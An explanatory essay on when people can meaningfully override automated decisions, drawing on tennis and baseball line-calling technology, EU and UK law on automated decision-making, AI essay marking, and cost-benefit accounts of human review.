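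Frances Tiafoe had lost out in a similar way in Montreal the week before, while serving at 4–5 and 30–all against Alejandro Tabilo. Open Court (2024) reports that the ATP, which runs the men's tour, announced a new rule two days after Fritz's match. If the review official, who monitors the line-calling system, decides during a rally that a ball was out earlier in the point, that decision stands even though the system didn't call it.

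Under the new rule, an answer can count even if it arrives late, which wasn't true for either player. But the ATP's wording covers only what the review official determines during the rally, so it doesn't clearly settle a case where the missed call is discovered just after the last shot. The rule also doesn't help if the system has no record of the ball, as happened at Wimbledon a year later.

### Wimbledon 2025: an umpire who saw the ball out

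Wimbledon replaced its line judges with live electronic calls in 2025. In a fourth-round match on Centre Court on 6 July, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova had a game point at 4–4 in the first set. Her opponent, Sonay Kartal, hit a backhand clearly beyond the baseline, but the system did not call it out. The operators had mistakenly turned off tracking on part of the server's side of the court for one game.

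Sky Sports' *Wimbledon officials apologise to players after line-calling technology turned off in malfunction* (2025) gives the organisers' account. The system missed three calls during that game. The chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, made the first two himself, although nobody had told him that the tracking was off. After the third, he stopped the match and consulted the review official, and the players replayed the point. Pavlyuchenkova lost the replayed point and then the game, but she won the match.

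Helwerth noticed the missing call, and Pavlyuchenkova said he told her afterwards that he had also seen the ball out. He had stopped play, so he had time, but he lacked clear authority to award the point. Tennis.com's *Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova says she 'gets Jelena Ostapenko's point'* (2025) notes that the Grand Slam rulebook had no equivalent of the ATP's new rule, and that it was unclear when a chair umpire could overrule the technology as he would a line judge. The organisers said that Helwerth had followed the established process. Oddly, that process let him call two balls out himself but led to a replay on the third, especially since the certification rules' fault log has an entry for missing calls that force the umpire to step in.

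Helwerth also had to decide what to do without knowing that the system was off, although he knew where the ball had landed. On a close ball, an umpire should usually trust a working system over his own eyes, so its silence is good evidence that the ball was in. If the system is off, its silence is no evidence, and the umpire's own view is the best available.

Fritz, who also played at Wimbledon that day, asked why the umpire was there if he wasn't going to call the ball, according to the Associated Press (2025). Pavlyuchenkova thought Helwerth was probably scared to make such a big decision, and that umpires needed a clear plan for when the system goes down. She seems right, because an umpire who awards the point on his own authority takes all the blame if he is wrong, but if he orders a replay he can say he followed the procedure.

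Replaying the point helped Kartal, who had hit the ball out, although she thought it was the fairest solution. It would have been if nobody had known where the ball landed, but the right call would have given Pavlyuchenkova the game. If Pavlyuchenkova had a single game point and won 60% of the points on her serve, the replay left her with about an 88% chance of winning the game. On average, it took about an eighth of a game from her and gave it to Kartal.

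After a review, the organisers removed the operators' ability to turn off the tracking manually. This should prevent the same mistake, but it doesn't help an umpire when a camera fails or something blocks its view. The ATP had responded to its failures by giving an official's ruling more force, whereas Wimbledon announced a change to the machine. Automatically warning the umpire whenever part of the court has no tracking would deal with more kinds of failure, as would a written rule that the umpire's call stands in those cases.

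Line judges would have solved this problem, because one of them was responsible for that baseline. The old challenge system, which some fans wanted back, would not have solved it by itself, because challenges to the line judges' calls relied on the same kind of tracking.

### What Wimbledon's video review covers

In 2026 Wimbledon introduced video review on six show courts, letting players contest certain judgement calls by the chair umpire. These included "not-up" (the ball bounces twice before a player reaches it), "foul shot" (a player hits the ball illegally) and "touch" (the ball brushes a player) (Wimbledon, 2026). Players could also claim hindrance, meaning that the opponent had distracted or obstructed them. Reviews were unlimited, but players could request one only when a call ended the point, when they stopped play immediately or, for hindrance, straight after the point.

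Players could not use video review to challenge electronic line calls, SuperSport's *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* reported. This restriction makes sense for close balls. Ordinary video replay measures less accurately than a tracking system, so an official relying on it would be right less often than the system. There is also no human ruling to review, since the umpire didn't make the call.

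The restriction makes less sense when a ball lands far out and the system makes no call. Television replays showed plainly that Kartal's shot was out. Wimbledon could allow video review of a line call only when the tracking system has not measured the bounce, which would cover failures like this one without opening every close call to review.

Wimbledon also began showing "out" and "fault" calls on its scoreboards in 2026, according to Sky Sports' *Wimbledon video review technology will be available on six courts* (2026). The display helps players who don't hear the recorded voice, but it still shows no call both when a ball lands in and when the system fails to track it. An indicator of whether the tracking is working would be more useful to an umpire in Helwerth's position.

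Time limits can also be too generous. The Indian Express (2026) describes a rally at Indian Wells, another tournament with video review, in which Jack Draper raised his hands because he thought a ball had gone long. Daniil Medvedev played on for several shots, lost the rally, then claimed hindrance and was awarded the point. He could wait to see whether he won the rally before deciding to object, whereas the player in Cincinnati lost a point because he hadn't objected early enough.

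### Why the French Open keeps its line judges

The French Open is the only Grand Slam tournament that still uses line judges. Its director, Amélie Mauresmo, defended them in 2026, saying that electronic calling had not been completely reliable at the clay-court tournaments before it. She also said that nobody had really pressed for a change and that the tournament wanted to reaffirm its trust in human officials, but she left the decision for 2027 open (Hindustan Times' *French Open boss rejects electronic line-calling despite Casper Ruud controversy*). Gilles Moretton, president of the French Tennis Federation, has said the federation wants to keep its referees for as long as it can.

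Mauresmo's comments followed a disputed call in Casper Ruud's match against João Fonseca. Ruud led 8–7 in the second-set tiebreak when Fonseca hit a forehand down the line. A spectator indicated that it was out, so the umpire inspected the mark in the clay and ruled it in. Electronic tracking on television showed the ball out, and an out call would have given Ruud the set. Fonseca won the tiebreak 10–8 and later the match.

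This umpire was much better placed than Helwerth. Somebody had pointed out the possible mistake, the umpire had physical evidence and time to inspect it, and the umpire's ruling was final. If the television tracking was right, the ruling was still wrong. A person can have all the authority and time they need and still be misled by a mark.

Paul Hawkins, who invented Hawk-Eye, argues that the tracking is accurate on clay and that the marks cause the confusion. He told BBC Sport that a ball can clip the line and leave a mark that looks out, according to EssentiallySports' *Ex-Pro Calls Out French Open Over Line Calling* (2026). In Ruud's match, the mark and the tracking disagreed in the opposite direction. Hawkins also said that judging by the marks is still fair if players accept it.

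Imperfect reliability is a weak reason to reject the machine unless line judges do better on clay. A better argument for keeping people involved is that when a system misses a ball on clay, the umpire can climb down and look at the mark, so an obvious failure like the one on Centre Court would be easy to correct. This is a reason to keep someone who can overrule the machine, but not necessarily to keep line judges for every call.

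### A reviewer who approves every score in seconds

Sports bodies largely write their own rules about overrides. Employers and exam boards must also comply with the law, and much of that law depends on whether a person was really involved in the decision. Suppose a reviewer has full authority to change machine scores but approves every one within five seconds. Reading a 300-word essay at 250 words a minute takes 72 seconds, so the reviewer can't have read it and has almost no chance of noticing that its score is wrong.

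A reviewer's speed is better evidence of a problem than their approval rate. If the machine is wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of its scores and has about a 37% chance of approving 100 in a row. A regulator who looked only at approval rates could mistake a careful reviewer for a careless one when the system is accurate.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

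Under guidance that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having somebody click "approve". Somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision must exercise meaningful oversight. A reviewer who spends five seconds on a decision isn't doing that, even with the authority to change it.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.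 If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would lose much of their protection, because the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

On this reasoning, a reviewer who approves every score in seconds makes no difference, because the score has already decided the outcome. The ruling is harder to apply to careful reviewers. Suppose an exam board's reviewers read every essay and agree with an accurate machine 99% of the time. The final marks follow the machine's as closely as they would with careless reviewers, but the careful reviewers could have caught a mistake. A court would have to look at how the reviewers worked, as well as at the results, to tell the two groups apart.

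### Oversight and accuracy under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. It generally treats software that grades students, decides admissions or filters job applications as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and its main requirements match the four conditions fairly well.

| Condition | What Article 14 requires the system to make possible |
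|---|---|
| Notice a fault | Monitoring how the system operates and detecting anomalies |
| Know the right answer | Understanding the system's abilities and limits, and interpreting its output correctly |
| Act in time | Intervening in its operation or stopping it safely |
| Make the ruling count | Disregarding, overriding or reversing its output |

The second row is the weakest match, because a person can understand exactly how a marking system works and still not know what mark an essay deserves. Article 26 also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

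Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life, and its instructions must state how accurate it is and by which measures. The Act sets no minimum, so a provider has to justify its own figure. Tennis's certification rules limit how many millimetres off a Gold system may be, but Article 15 doesn't specify what QWK an essay-marking system must reach, or whether QWK is the right measure.

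These duties were due to apply to education and hiring on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Until then, anyone who objects to the five-second reviewer has to rely mainly on Article 22 and other existing law.

Even when Article 14 applies, a provider could comply with it and the review could still be worthless. The provider might supply a clear display, good training material and an override button, but an exam board might then expect its reviewers to get through 720 scripts an hour. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time for each case. A regulator could make a strong argument that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that speed, but it would be against the board more than the provider.

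### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision significantly affects someone, the organisation must give them information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Restrictions are tighter where the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records. According to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), the changes took effect on 5 February 2026.

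A person is meaningfully involved in an automated decision only if they can influence it before it takes effect and have the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it, according to *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated recruitment by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Someone who applies the system's output without considering whether it is appropriate is not meaningfully involved. Helping to design the scoring system doesn't count either, because designers do their work long before anyone applies for the job.

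The ICO found that managers often looked carefully at high-scoring candidates but were unlikely to review low-scoring ones. This suggested that the tools did more than support human decisions, although most of the employers the ICO spoke to believed that was all they did. In the ICO's example, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green, and a manager studies the greens but only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button and was trained to review every score. A single hiring process can therefore include both human and automated decisions, depending on the candidate.

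The five-second reviewer clearly fails this test, but the consequences may be modest because the employer doesn't have to stop using automated scoring. It can either make the review meaningful for every candidate or admit that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO as saying that the new law changed "a prohibition with exceptions" into "a right of challenge with safeguards". As with Texas's rescoring requests, a candidate who never asks for human intervention may then never get it.

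The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An override button that the reviewer never presses would probably be enough to keep a decision from counting as entirely automated.

A person can also pass the ICO's test and still make decisions worse. In Hoffman and colleagues' hiring study, managers had the authority to reject the job test's ratings and often did, so their involvement was clearly meaningful. But the managers who rejected the most ratings hired people who left sooner. The law protects applicants from having nobody consider their case, though it doesn't guarantee that a person will choose better than the machine.

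### AI as the only marker in English exams

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, does not let awarding organisations rely on the safeguards alone. In September 2023 it told them that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules (Ofqual, 2024). It bans this partly because the rules require human judgement in marking, and partly as a precaution, since bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make the marks unfair. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* traces the ban to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person who uses criteria to judge what a learner has achieved. Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026, but its approach "remains the same", according to a notice in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

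A reviewer who approves AI marks in five seconds has formally awarded them, but can't have read the work or judged it against any criteria, so this arrangement ought not to be acceptable. It is less clear how much more the reviewer would have to do. Williamson says a key question for regulators is what type and degree of human involvement accountability requires, and notes that it is hard to add human review without losing the time that AI was supposed to save. Her options range from second-marking every script to having experts monitor only the overall statistics.

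The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents exam boards, has issued guidance that lets teachers use chatbots to help mark coursework, as long as AI is never the sole or primary means of marking. HeadTopics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots* reports strong criticism from Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's School in London, who said there was no evidence that general chatbots could mark fairly or accurately and that teachers had received no training in using them this way. The ban on AI as the primary means of marking is also hard to enforce, because a mark sheet doesn't show whether a teacher reached a mark by careful reading or copied it from a chatbot.

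Ofqual's policy also depends on what counts as AI. Under the policy, computer-based marking that follows criteria set by human experts is an example of a system that isn't AI. In Texas, about 27,200 students lost credit on text-entry answers because of fixed scoring rules, which suggests that such systems need checking too.

Ofqual's case rests partly on accuracy, but *Using AI in marking* (2026) also argues that students expect trained examiners to judge their work and that a student who challenges a mark needs to know how somebody arrived at it. Current AI systems may give an unreliable explanation or none. This is a good argument for having a person who can explain and defend the mark, even if the machine were slightly more accurate. It doesn't justify having someone approve the mark without reading the student's work, since that person couldn't explain it either.

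### Can a required reviewer make a poor system look safe?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that requiring human oversight can backfire. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies call for, so the requirement can legitimise a faulty system without fixing it. An agency that would not let a poor algorithm decide alone can add a reviewer, say that a person makes the decisions, and blame the reviewer if something goes wrong.

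Suppose a machine gets 20% of its scores wrong and a hurried reviewer corrects 5% of those errors. The error rate falls to 19%, not counting any correct scores the reviewer changes to wrong ones. This should not make the system much more acceptable, but it lets the organisation describe every score as human-reviewed. The ICO's findings suggest that this danger is real, since most of the employers sincerely described their systems as decision support when the regulator regarded the decisions as automated.

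One reply is that if the requirement were abolished, the machine would still get 20% of its scores wrong, and nobody would be there to step in when it failed completely, as the tracking did at Wimbledon. A legal duty also gives a rejected applicant something to enforce. The law can require accuracy separately, as Article 15 does, so that having a reviewer doesn't excuse an inaccurate machine.

The reply succeeds against anyone who wants to remove reviewers altogether, but Green doesn't want that. Before agencies use an algorithm, he wants them to show that using it is appropriate and that people can actually oversee it as proposed, and to submit that evidence to public review. Article 15 meets only part of this objection, because it sets no minimum accuracy and covers the machine but not the person reviewing its output.

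An organisation can get much of the evidence Green asks for by slipping scores it knows are wrong into a reviewer's ordinary work. If the reviewer approves 20 out of 20, they very likely correct fewer than 14% of errors of that kind, because a reviewer who caught 14% would miss all 20 only about 5% of the time. The test also needs scores known to be right, to measure false overrides, although the five-second reviewer would make none.

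## What overrides cost and what they gain

The drawbacks of human review can outweigh the value of the corrections, even when the reviewer is careful and has full authority. The organisation has to pay for the reviewer's time, and somebody waits longer for a result. Reviewers also change some correct scores to incorrect ones. Even a correct override may come too late to undo the harm, as when a student's fail is changed to a pass after the university has filled the course. When a person decides first and a machine checks the decision, the prospect of being overturned can change how that person decides.

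An organisation can weigh these costs in a simple account for the whole programme:

net gain = L × (errors removed − errors added) − cost of reviewing − cost of delay

Here L is the average loss from a wrong ruling. If one kind of mistake does more harm than another, each kind needs its own L. An organisation can decide whether a single case is worth referring without knowing whether its review programme as a whole is worthwhile.

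### An account for 100,000 essays

All the figures in this example are invented. A machine marks 100,000 essays and gets the pass-or-fail result wrong on 5,000 of them. Each wrong result does $200 of harm. Having a person read an essay costs $5, and the candidate's longer wait costs another $1. The 15,000 essays with the most doubtful machine results contain 3,000 of the 5,000 mistakes. Reviewers correct half of the mistakes in the essays they read. They also wrongly change 4% of the correct results among the doubtful essays and 1% among the rest, where they have less reason to disagree with the machine.

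| | No review | Selective review | Full second marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays a person reads | 0 | 15,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong results corrected | 0 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Right results made wrong | 0 | 480 | 1,310 |
| Wrong results at the end | 5,000 | 3,980 | 3,810 |
| Harm avoided | $0 | $204,000 | $238,000 |
| Cost of reading and delay | $0 | $90,000 | $600,000 |
| Net gain | $0 | $114,000 | −$362,000 |

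Full second marking leaves the fewest wrong results, but by a small margin. The extra 85,000 readings cost $510,000 and remove 170 more errors, which is $3,000 per error. A board that licenses surgeons might be willing to pay that, but one that awards a basic literacy certificate probably wouldn't.

If a wrong result did $600 of harm, full marking would have a net benefit of $114,000 over no review, while selective review would have a net benefit of $522,000. Comparing full marking only with no review would make full marking look like a good choice and hide the larger benefit of selective review.

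The result for the easy essays is also fragile. If reviewers changed 1.3% of the right results there to wrong ones, they would add about 1,080 errors while correcting 1,000. They would then fail the override condition, and no value of L could justify the extra reading.

The account leaves out the value of random checks. Suppose the board reads 3,000 essays at random for $18,000, and the readings have a one-in-ten chance of exposing a fault that would otherwise have wrongly failed 2,000 students. The expected saving is 200 wrong results, or $40,000, so the readings would be worth paying for even if the reviewers never improved an essay's mark.

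### Rescoring bills and lost time

Real prices can be much higher than $5. Texas charges $50 for an unsuccessful rescoring request. At that price, the selective review in the example would be worth its cost only if a wrong result did more than $750 of harm, although the fee is probably a poor guide to what a reader earns.

Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal* (2025) reported that Arlington, the Texas district that successfully appealed six schools' ratings, faced a bill of over $200,000 in such fees for more than 4,000 tests. CBS News later reported a figure of more than $170,000. Both may be right, because the district made 4,370 requests, which would cost $218,500 at full price, but owed nothing for those that succeeded.

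The superintendent said that scores had risen on 25% of the tests returned so far in grades 3 to 8, and on 16% for high-school courses. At those rates, the district paid about $150 for each higher score in the lower grades and about $260 in high school. The district's bill understates the full cost because the state also had to have someone read the tests whose scores rose.

Arlington had to wait as well as pay. It sent in its tests in June, and in late July the state agency told it that a problem at the agency would keep the new scores out of that summer's school ratings. The superintendent, quoted in The Dallas Express, said that Dallas and other districts got their results sooner. Arlington said that five of its schools received lower grades than they deserved as a result, and it had to appeal to get them changed. A flat charge for delay, like the $1 in the essay example, can't represent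 this, because a late result may do almost no harm until a deadline passes and then do a great deal.

Delay is easier to measure in baseball. The average nine-inning game took 3 minutes 43 seconds longer in 2026 than in 2025, and MLB attributed 61 seconds of that to ball-strike challenges, according to AP's *MLB average game time up nearly 4 minutes to 2:42* (2026). That is about 26 seconds per corrected call. Video review of other decisions is much slower. KSL reports that these reviews averaged 1 minute 25 seconds and 52.9% succeeded, so each correction took about 2 minutes 40 seconds.

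The pitch clock and other changes in 2023 shortened baseball games by roughly 25 minutes, according to Fox Sports' *MLB games are lasting a little longer this season* (2026), and challenges added back about 4% of that time. MLB's commissioner, Rob Manfred, called the longer games "a price I'm prepared to pay" for greater accuracy (Front Office Sports, 2026).

### Why a wrong "out" call is harder to put right

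Correcting a mistake can't always restore what was lost. Almog and fellow economists explain how this happened in tennis when players could challenge line judges' calls.

If officials call a ball in during a rally and a challenge shows it was out, the challenger wins the point, because the rally should have ended when the ball landed. A first serve is different only because the server normally gets a second serve.

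Suppose the ball lands in but the officials call it out. The call stops play, and if Hawk-Eye then shows that the ball was in, the players can't resume the rally from where it stopped. The chair umpire has to judge whether the player facing the shot could have returned it, then either award the point or order a replay. Either player may dispute that judgement. A replay can also be unfair, as it was to Pavlyuchenkova at Wimbledon. If the player who hit the good shot had an 80% chance of winning the rally and has a 60% chance of winning the replay, the wrong call has lowered her chance of winning the point by 20 percentage points, even though the officials corrected it.

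An official who isn't sure where a ball landed therefore has a reason to call the ball in. If the call is wrong, the machine can correct it cleanly.

### Tennis officials before and after Hawk-Eye review

Almog and colleagues tested whether officials responded in this way. Some tournaments recorded bounces with Hawk-Eye before players could use it to challenge calls, so the researchers could check officials' calls against the same kind of measurement with and without review. Their data cover 698 men's singles matches between 2005 and 2008, with 109 from seven tournaments without review and 589 from 28 with it. They left out clay courts, where umpires could already change a call after inspecting the ball's mark.

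The records gave the position of each bounce and the winner of each point, but not the officials' calls, so the researchers had to infer them. If a player hit the ball out and still won the point, the officials must have called it in. If every shot in a rally landed in and the last player to hit the ball lost the point, the officials must have called the last shot out. For matches with review, records of challenges showed which calls Hawk-Eye had reversed. The researchers matched these challenges to points and checked the results against video of 43 matches, which showed that 136 of 144 challenges had been matched correctly.

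They then compared calls on balls that landed at similar distances from the line, adjusting for ball speed, the score, the round and the level of the tournament. On balls up to 20 mm out, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. On balls up to 20 mm in, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. The share of all balls within 20 mm of the line that officials called in rose from 43% to 49% with review. Some of this shift probably corrected the officials' old bias towards calling balls out.

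Officials did not become measurably less accurate overall. Within 100 mm of the line, their initial error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, but the standard error was 0.8 points, so the true change could easily be zero. This is some evidence against the worry that people take less care when a machine will catch their mistakes. But on serves within 20 mm of the line, errors rose by 7.3 points from about 32%. On other shots, which are much slower, errors within 100 mm fell by 2.3 points. Perhaps officials who fear a public reversal can concentrate harder on a ball travelling at 80 km/h, but at 150 km/h concentration may not help and they can only change which way they guess.

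The study did not randomly assign which tournaments got review. Nearly all the tournaments without it came earlier, more of them were at the highest level, and the data don't identify individual officials. The estimates are also imprecise because there were so few tournaments. The 95% interval for the 8.6-point rise runs from about zero to 16 points, and the 4.1-point fall on its own could well be due to chance.

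The difference between the two sides of the line is better evidence. Errors on balls just out rose by 14.5 points relative to errors on balls up to 40 mm in (interval about 2 to 26 points). When the researchers used only tournaments observed both with and without review, the difference fell to 10.2 points, and they could no longer rule out chance.

Changes within matches make the explanation more believable. Officials became more likely to call later close balls in after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, and less likely to after it reversed an "in" call. The response to a reversed "out" call was larger, by 8.9 points for each additional reversal. Differences between tournaments can't explain a change partway through a match, although players don't challenge calls at random.

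Umpires probably had a motive besides avoiding reversals. Review corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls but only 22% of mistaken "out" calls, so umpires who cared only about reversals would have had reason to call more balls out. Instead they called more balls in, which fits the idea that they wanted to avoid the awkward ruling that follows a reversed "out" call. A senior official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to do this.

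### Counting the officials' response

Officials may make different mistakes once a review system is in place. If they do, a tournament deciding whether to buy one can't accurately predict how many mistakes the system would correct from the ones its officials make now. Almog and colleagues measure how much difference this change makes.

For each kind of mistake, let E₀ be the share of calls that officials get wrong without review and E₁ the share that they initially get wrong with it. Review corrects a share η of these mistakes. An uncorrected mistake causes a loss w, and remedying a corrected one costs k, which includes the harm that a replay can't undo. With review, the average mistake therefore costs

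ℓ = (1 − η)w + ηk

Review saves E₀(w − ℓ) per call if officials don't change how they make calls, and E₀w − E₁ℓ if they do. The tournament adds the savings for the two kinds of mistake and compares the total with the system's cost per call.

The study's raw counts for balls within 100 mm of the line supply the numbers.

| Per 100 calls | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial mistakes without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.88 |
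| Initial mistakes with review | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.47 |
| Mistakes that review corrected | 2.09 | 1.35 | 3.45 |
| Mistakes left | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

If officials had kept making the same mistakes as before, the correction rates imply that review would have removed 3.68 errors per 100 calls. Errors actually fell from 13.88 to 9.02 per 100 calls, a drop of 4.86, or 32% more than predicted. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm and remedies cost nothing, counting how officials responded to review justifies spending 32% more on the system.

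A contemporary report put Hawk-Eye's price at $40,000 to $50,000 per court for a week. Almog and colleagues take the higher figure and assume 25 matches with 25 close calls each, which comes to $80 per close call. Hawk-Eye would justify that price if each error cost the tournament $2,174, assuming officials didn't respond to the system, or $1,645 given how they did respond.

The advantage disappears if mistaken "in" calls are much more harmful than mistaken "out" calls. With review, officials made 0.59 more mistaken "in" calls per 100 calls, and about 0.39 of them went uncorrected. They made 2.01 fewer mistaken "out" calls, which left 1.57 fewer uncorrected. The two effects balance when a mistaken "in" call does about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call (1.57 / 0.39). Above that ratio, counting the officials' response lowers the system's estimated value, although review still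 removes more harm than it causes. At a ratio of ten to one, a mistaken "out" call would have to cause a $435 loss to justify the system's price, up from $386 if officials didn't respond.

If correcting a mistake costs as much as leaving it alone, corrections save nothing. A tournament that ignored how officials respond to review would then pay nothing for it. But officials made 1.4 fewer initial mistakes per 100 calls, which would justify the $50,000 if each mistake cost at least $5,650.

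The 32% figure is less certain than it looks, because it depends almost entirely on the fall in the total number of initial mistakes. After adjusting for differences between matches, that fall could not be distinguished from zero. If each extra mistaken "in" call had replaced one mistaken "out" call, counting the response would have justified only about 2% more spending. The method and the warning about fixed behaviour are sound, but the 32% figure is too uncertain for a tournament to use in its budget.

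### Baseball umpires under the challenge system

Two studies of the 2026 season looked for similar responses among baseball umpires. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million pitches that umpires called between 2015 and August 2026, along with 8,447 challenges. They separated two things that an accuracy figure combines: where an umpire puts the edge of the strike zone, and how sharply the calls change there. Their model gives the probability that an umpire calls a strike as

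P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ))

where d is how many inches the pitch is inside the edge of a fixed reference zone. The umpire's own edge, where half the calls are strikes, lies α inches outside the reference. A smaller σ means a sharper edge. If σ is 1 inch, a pitch 1 inch inside the umpire's own edge is a strike 73% of the time, and if σ is half an inch, the figure is 88%.

In 2026, when their calls could be challenged, umpires moved the edges of their strike zone inwards by more than the trend since 2015 predicted, except at the top. They also got better at telling balls from strikes, but not clearly by more than the trend predicted.

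This reduced wrong strikes far more than it changed wrong balls. Among ordinary fastballs close to an edge, umpires called strikes on 25% of pitches outside the zone, down from an average of 42% in 2015–2025. They called balls on 15% of pitches inside the zone, the same as before. With changeups, which are slower, wrong strikes fell from 41% to 20%, but wrong balls rose from 13% to 18%.

Baseball also changed the definition of the strike zone in 2026, on the same day that challenges began. Lee and colleagues judge every season by the new zone, so some of the earlier calls they count as mistakes were right under the rules of the time. Umpires may have moved the edges of the zone they call because they feared challenges, because the official zone had changed, or both. The researchers allow for differences in the official zone in their model, but they can't separate the effects of the two changes.

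This problem is less of a concern for the findings on how umpires responded to losing a challenge. The researchers compared pitches after an overturned call with pitches after a call that ABS upheld. When ABS changed a ball to a strike, umpires became more willing to call strikes at that edge of the zone for the rest of the game, but not clearly at the other edges. When it changed a strike to a ball, they seemed to become less willing to call strikes, though this could have been chance. Neither adjustment was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game. Umpires seem to compensate for a few innings after a reversal without learning much about the zone.

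According to Almog and colleagues' summary, *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that umpires' thresholds can shift when the pressure from challenges within a game is uneven. Pressure might be uneven if, for example, one team had used up its challenges and the other had not. If umpires then gave close calls to the team that could still object, a scheme meant to correct mistakes would shift some of them onto the team that couldn't. Lee and colleagues tested how umpires reacted to a ruling that had already happened, not to challenges they might face next, so their results don't settle whether umpires do this.

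The motive in baseball may also differ from the one in tennis. Changing a ball to a strike is usually no harder than the reverse, since the pitch is over either way and officials only have to correct the count. The difficulty of correcting a call therefore can't explain why umpires moved inwards. Embarrassment might partly explain it. According to theScore, one manager told reporters that umpires were very aware of challenges because nobody wants to be embarrassed at their job.

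The 61 seconds per game may leave out time added by the change in umpires' calls. If umpires call fewer strikes on the edges, batters will probably see more pitches, and games will last longer even when nobody challenges.

### When a person reviews the machine

In tennis and baseball, a person ruled first and a machine checked the call. A machine that marks essays first has no reputation to protect, so it won't mark them differently because a person may overturn its scores. An exam board can therefore start by multiplying the number of mistakes the machine already makes by the share that reviewers correct, although the same simple calculation misled the tennis tournament.

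Overrides can still change how the people who run the machine behave. A vendor might put less effort into fixing faults that reviewers correct, or a board might accept a less accurate machine because somebody will check its scores. Tennis officials didn't measurably slacken when their calls could be overruled, but their mistakes were shown on a stadium screen, so their example offers little reassurance to a board whose vendor never hears about the corrections.

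Reviewers may also change their behaviour, especially if someone can overturn their decisions. Students have no reason to appeal high marks, so a reviewer who wants to avoid appeals has a reason to be generous, as tennis officials had a reason to call close balls in. None of these studies tested exam reviewers, so the size of any change is unknown.

Before a board can use the tennis framework, it also needs to include a term for the errors that reviewers introduce. Almog and colleagues treat Hawk-Eye's rulings as correct, so in their account review never makes a right call wrong, but human reviewers sometimes do. If reviewers removed mistakes as effectively as Hawk-Eye review did but also made 2% of the right calls wrong, they would add 1.75 errors per 100 calls, and the net reduction in errors would fall from 4.86 to 3.11 per 100 calls. The researchers expect their results to apply mainly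 where the reviewing system is highly accurate, since people can reasonably dispute a less reliable one.

The difficulty of correcting a mistake matters whether a machine or a person rules first. An automated "out" call stops a rally just as a line judge's does. An exam board can raise a mark in September, but it may not be able to recover a university place that went to somebody else in August. A board that knows which mistakes are hardest to undo can send more of those cases to a person before it releases the results, when an override only requires someone to read the work.

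A board also needs to keep the machine's original score. Almog and colleagues had to infer officials' calls from who won each rally, and Lee and colleagues had to reverse the recorded outcome of every overturned pitch to recover the umpire's original call. If a board keeps only the final mark after a review, it can't work out how many errors the reviewers removed or added.
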